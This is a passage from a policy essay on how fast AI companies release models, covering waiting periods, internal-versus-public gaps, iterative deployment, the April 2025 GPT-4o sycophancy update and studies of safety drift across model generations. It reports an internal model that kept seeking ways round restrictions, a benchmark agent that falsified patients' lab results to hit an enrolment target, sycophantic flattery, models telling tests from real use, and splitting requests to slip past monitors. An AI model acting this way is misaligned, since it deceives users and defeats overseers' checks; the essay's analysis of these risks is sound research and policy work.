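Making improvements in many small steps would be a less effective way to avoid the wait, because the developer must compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains add up until the rule applies. The FAA's changed product rule, which takes earlier changes to an aircraft into account, has a similar purpose. Anthropic's promise is easier to get around, because the company decides which models advance the frontier.

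The AI Futures Project has also discussed a much stricter version, which would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. A company would find it harder to meet this rule with a steady supply of recent checkpoints, because nine months is almost five times OpenAI's median interval between releases.

### The gap between internal and public models

A company that pauses public releases can still use its newest models internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that employees could misuse such a model, the model could act against the company's wishes, or someone could steal its weights.

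The gap between internal and public models is already large at Anthropic. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, measured it from a METR chart that dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. Between late February and late September 2026, internal models led by an average of about 5 points on an index called AECI. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, so if points on the two indexes are similar in size, the gap equals roughly four months of progress.

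Anthropic's November measures could widen this gap, because the general release of new models has no date, while internal capabilities research can start after 14 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use, because delaying only the release would leave outsiders knowing less about what the most capable models can do, just as those models begin to contribute more to research.

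Brinton proposes restricting companies to publicly released models for their own research. This would give them a strong reason not to keep their best models to themselves, but it could also push them to release a model too early. Public and internal use also carry different risks. Anthropic is holding models back because its filters can't yet stop strangers from misusing them, and misuse is less of a problem among a few thousand employees whom the company can identify and monitor. Brinton's argument is much stronger if the worry is that the model itself might sabotage research or escape.

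### Whether rivals gain

The usual objection to slowing down alone is that competitors won't slow down too. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

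That is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's estimate. If the training delay holds up Anthropic's research by only two or three days, rivals can't gain much of a research lead from it. They could still gain commercially if Anthropic's next base model reaches customers six weeks later than planned. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. A longer wait would do more for safety but would also set Anthropic back further, so the objection is stronger against more effective measures.

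In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its rivals don't follow. The company could start immediately because it would only have to define the pause for its own teams. This would limit the risk to a few months of lost ground rather than permanent defeat. The company would still have to judge whether its rivals had slowed down, and OpenAI's normal-looking release dates in 2026 show how hard that could be. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026), calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions.

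Competition with China makes pausing harder. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of weeks would fit easily within that lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as limits on chip exports. Lifland accepts that a domestic slowdown would help but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China.

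### What a company can learn while it waits

A waiting period makes a model safer only if the company uses the time well. Adler said that companies needed to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's hold on its largest run was better in this respect than a plain waiting period, because it ended only once new safety and security requirements were in place. But OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them. A fixed number of days is easier for outsiders to check and harder for managers to shorten, though a company can let the days pass without doing any useful tests.

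A pause can combine a minimum wait with a list of tests that the developer must finish before the pause ends. Anthropic's training delay comes close, since it has a minimum length and can be extended. Anthropic's published promise of a 14-day wait specifies only the number of days.

miclchen notes that a 14-day wait contains ten working days, half the 20 that are appropriate for most outside evaluations under the EU's code of practice. annawang would lengthen the wait, expecting more capable models to have problems that take longer to appear, such as those involving large groups of agents, memory or very long tasks.

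## Whether heavy use and small steps make up for short intervals

Waiting gives a company time to test a model, but some faults appear only when people use it. OpenAI argues that releasing models often and in small steps therefore helps make them safer.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls this approach **iterative deployment**. In its early 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers should treat today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for, which is why OpenAI at first held back GPT-2. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, where developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

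OpenAI gives three reasons for releasing models this way. Real use shows the company how people misuse a model and where it fails, society gets time to adapt to a series of modest changes, and people get the benefits sooner.

Small steps make up for short intervals less than they seem to, because they don't slow the overall pace. Companies can deliver the same yearly gain in ability in two large steps or seven small ones. Small steps still give an earlier warning, and they can make a fault easier to trace because less has changed.

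Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in this statement. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is especially hard to gather in eight weeks. However, OpenAI says it may restrict a model to trusted users or controlled settings if the risks become unacceptable. It also calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

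OpenAI's best recent example comes from a very limited release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. The company's tests hadn't caught this. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions, and then restored limited access.

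This is good evidence that use reveals things tests miss, but much weaker evidence for frequent public releases, because OpenAI learned all of this from a small group of its own staff, whom it could monitor closely.

### Does slow adoption give society time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give a different reason not to worry much about release dates. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Each moves at its own speed, and adoption is slow, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society.

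Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the distinction with law firms. A developer trains a new language model, another company uses it to build a better legal research tool, and law firms then have to decide to use the tool throughout their work. A new model every 56 days doesn't mean that law firms change how they work that often. Narayanan adds in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. A law firm that takes two years to adopt a tool has time to test the tool itself.

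But individuals have adopted chatbots very quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, less than three years after its launch, and that no earlier technology had spread as fast. By then, over 70% of messages were unrelated to work, so most use didn't depend on an employer's decision.

Slow adoption limits how many people a first version affects, but it doesn't give existing users more time before the next one. Once a law firm uses a research tool, for example, the supplier may be able to replace the model inside it overnight. And a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need anyone else to adopt it.

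Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that every effect will be slow or easy to foresee. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, notes that AI companions and some of the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. Their argument is more convincing for changes that depend on organisations, such as the automation of office work, than for harm that a chatbot can do in a private conversation.

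### What eight weeks of use could reveal

Heavy use is the strongest part of OpenAI's case. Chatterji and colleagues counted an average of 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025. Eight weeks at that rate comes to about 147 billion messages. If every message were an independent trial of one model and none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 49 billion by the rule of three.

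Laboratory tests fall far short of this. The tester in the first section, who ran 80,000 trials without a failure in eight weeks, could only put the failure rate below about 1 in 27,000, which would still allow nearly 100,000 failures a day at ChatGPT's volume.

The table shows how soon failures of different rarity should occur at that volume.

| Failure rate per message | Expected failures in eight weeks | Time until at least one is 95% likely |
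|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 147,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 147 | 27 hours |
| 1 in 49 billion | 3 | 56 days |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.15 | about 3 years |

The message count is probably an underestimate for 2026. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and a year later OpenAI had more than a billion active users across its products, according to CTV News. But ChatGPT runs several models at once, and a model that handled a tenth of the messages would need ten times as long to reach each row. Messages in the same conversation also aren't independent, which further reduces the effective number of trials.

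Even with a large allowance for both, a failure that affects one message in a million will happen on the first day, though the company may not find out about it.

### Failures that nobody reports

If users recognise and report only one failure in 10,000, about 30,000 failures have to happen before there is a 95% chance of even one report. At one failure per million messages, that takes 11 days instead of two minutes.

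In general, if a fraction *d* of failures leads to a report, the number that can happen before a report becomes 95% likely is

unreported failures = 3 ÷ *d*

The volume of use doesn't appear in this formula. More use brings the first report sooner, but about the same number of failures will have happened by then. To lower that number, a company has to get better at noticing failures, for example by having software check conversations or by asking users about their experience.

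A single report may not be enough either. A service with hundreds of millions of users receives complaints about so many things that staff usually need many similar reports before they see a pattern. Some failures are also hard for users to recognise. Someone who gets a plausible but wrong answer about a medicine may never learn that it was wrong, and someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to complain.

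### Harms that take longer than eight weeks

Eight weeks of use can't reveal a harm that takes six months to develop, even if people send billions of messages, just as a short drug trial can't reveal a slow side effect.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A person's heaviest use may therefore involve a later model than the one they started with. Researchers could follow that person across several models, but if the person became more isolated, it would be hard to say which model contributed.

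Measuring a chatbot's effect on its users also requires knowing what would have happened without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. The apps may contribute to this, but lonely people may also be more likely to install them. Another billion messages wouldn't separate these explanations, but a trial that randomly assigned a few thousand people to use the app or not might.

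### Misuse and new tools

The rule of three assumes that failures happen at a steady rate, but attackers look for them on purpose. If a model has helped no ordinary user plan an attack in eight weeks, we learn little about what a determined criminal could get out of it. A criminal who succeeds won't report it, and one success may do great damage. Bengio and colleagues note that people can still sometimes get harmful answers by breaking a request into smaller steps, each of which may look innocent to a monitor.

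Use does give developers some evidence about misuse, though only from the cases they catch. AI companies have found criminals and government-linked groups using their models in cyberattacks, which a laboratory test couldn't have shown.

Experience also becomes less relevant when a model gets new tools. A user may catch a chatbot's wrong advice about deleting files before acting on it, but an agent with access to the computer can delete them itself. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study of when AI agents break safety rules, compared two Claude models on some of the same tasks. Both broke the rules in 60% of data-handling runs and in all research-communication runs. They rarely or never did so in tasks such as managing computer systems and fixing code. This suggests that the task and the available tools may matter more than the choice of model, but the smaller model completed only 19 runs, too few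 for a firm conclusion.

If the pattern holds, it partly supports and partly weakens the case for relying on experience. Lessons about an agent with certain tools may still apply after a company replaces the model, but lessons from billions of ordinary conversations may not apply once the company gives the same model access to a user's email.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year without changing the model's name, so these updates don't appear in the usual counts of new models. The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

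OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Boeing and the FAA had similar trouble judging the combined effect of changes to the 737 MAX.

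The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and it trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

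Supporters of iterative deployment can point to how quickly OpenAI responded. It recognised the fault after three days, a detection ratio of about 0.05 at its median interval of 56 days. It still had the old version, so it could withdraw the new one before it understood the cause. A correction within a week would be very unusual in medicine or aviation.

But the GPT‑4o update was also the kind of small step that is supposed to be safe. OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old version couldn't undo anything they had already done on the model's advice.

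The case also shows that user feedback can mislead. The ratings probably helped cause the fault, and the trial results helped persuade OpenAI to release the model. People may like a flattering answer at first and object only after seeing many or comparing notes with others. Users noticed this fault within days because it was so exaggerated, but a less flattering version might have pleased them for months.

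OpenAI also did not need hundreds of millions of users to find the problem, since a sycophancy test could probably have caught it before release. The company has since added such tests to its release process and promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users go well. The update therefore supports the case for being able to withdraw a model quickly, but gives little support for releasing it with less testing.

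### When experience carries over to the next model

Frequent releases would matter less if each model behaved much like the one before. Researchers have begun to check this directly by giving successive models the same test.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested two generations of four model families with 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. The ranges cover prompts with and without images.

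| Family | Older model | Harmful answers | Newer model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 3.5 | under 3% | Sonnet 4.5 | 19–20% |
| GPT | GPT-4o | 4–7% | GPT-5 | 26–27% |
| Qwen | VL Plus | 32–36% | Omni | 34–35% |
| Pixtral | 12B | 63–72% | Large | 50–60% |

The ranking of the families stayed the same, so knowing which older model was safest would have helped someone choose among the newer ones. But the older models' rates were poor predictors of the newer models' rates. A hospital that expected Sonnet 4.5 to match its predecessor's 3% would have been wrong by a factor of more than six.

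The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper's summary gives smaller increases, of 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and a 5-point fall for Qwen. Part of the increase for Claude and GPT came with fewer outright refusals. A model that refuses less often is more useful for harmless requests, so the change may have been partly deliberate.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), since updated with models from 2026, tests what agents do when breaking a rule would help them meet a target. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. The rate of misconduct fell from the older model to the newer one in five of nine model families and rose in four, which is about the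 split expected by chance, though some of the differences may be noise.

Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in its 80 runs. Because those runs used only 40 different scenarios, Li and colleagues put the upper limit on the share of scenarios in which it would fail at 8.81%.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found better results for emotional support, with most model families improving steadily from one generation to the next on 30 scenarios. GPT-5 was the exception. It did much worse on restraint in giving advice, and the decline was not apparent from its average score. In a larger comparison of two Qwen models, the newer one scored 0.33 points lower on restraint but only 0.03 points lower overall. A company that checks only the average could easily miss such a change.

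A model's behaviour can change under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name in the API. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can update the model behind such a name without telling customers.

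### How to check whether old evidence still applies

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, recommends testing every update on two sets of requests. One stays the same so that testers can compare versions, and the other is new so that they can see how the model handles unfamiliar situations. It also proposes a simple measure of change:

*D* = share of requests for which the new version chooses a different type of response

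The types might be answering, declining or asking a person for help. If 30 of 1,000 requests change type, *D* is 3%, and testers know which 30 to read. Comparing failure rates is less informative, because the rate would stay the same if 15 responses got better and 15 got worse. But *D* doesn't count an answer that changes from right to wrong, so testers have to check accuracy separately.

Testers also need to know how much a model's answers vary when the model hasn't changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. But when they asked the same version the same questions again, they got a different result 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. A *D* of 3% might therefore reflect only this variation. Testers can run the old version twice and check whether the new version differs from it by more than the two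 runs differ from each other.

Testers would save a lot of work if they could predict which answers an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that does this reliably. One signal worked fairly well on programming problems for the update from Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5, but much less well for the next update, to Qwen 3.

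Experience with an old model therefore deserves some weight, but how much depends on the behaviour. An automated comparison of the two versions takes hours or days, so it fits easily into a 56-day interval, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. In April 2025, that would not have included flattery.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The problem is getting harder in one respect, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. They make no specific policy recommendations, but they favour layering safeguards so that one can catch what another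 misses.

One reasonable response is to demand more evidence when a mistake would be harder to reverse. A company needs little evidence before trying a new personality on a few thousand volunteers for a week, as long as it watches closely and can switch back. It needs much more before giving a model with strong hacking abilities to a billion people, since one attack could do lasting damage before anyone withdrew the model. Rules for developers can also be provisional. A government could require four weeks of outside testing now and shorten the period later if the tests rarely found anything developers had missed.

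Iterative deployment is hardest to rely on for models with downloadable weights, because it depends on being able to correct mistakes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on such models, says they come with "no undo button". Users can also remove the safeguards fairly easily, and the developer learns less from use that it can't monitor.

Researchers who download a model can study it for as long as they like, so they don't lose access when a company retires it. Years of study may reveal faults that eight weeks of use did not, but every copy already in circulation will still have them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore gives priority to testing for the worst misuse before release, including by someone who retrains the model to do harm.
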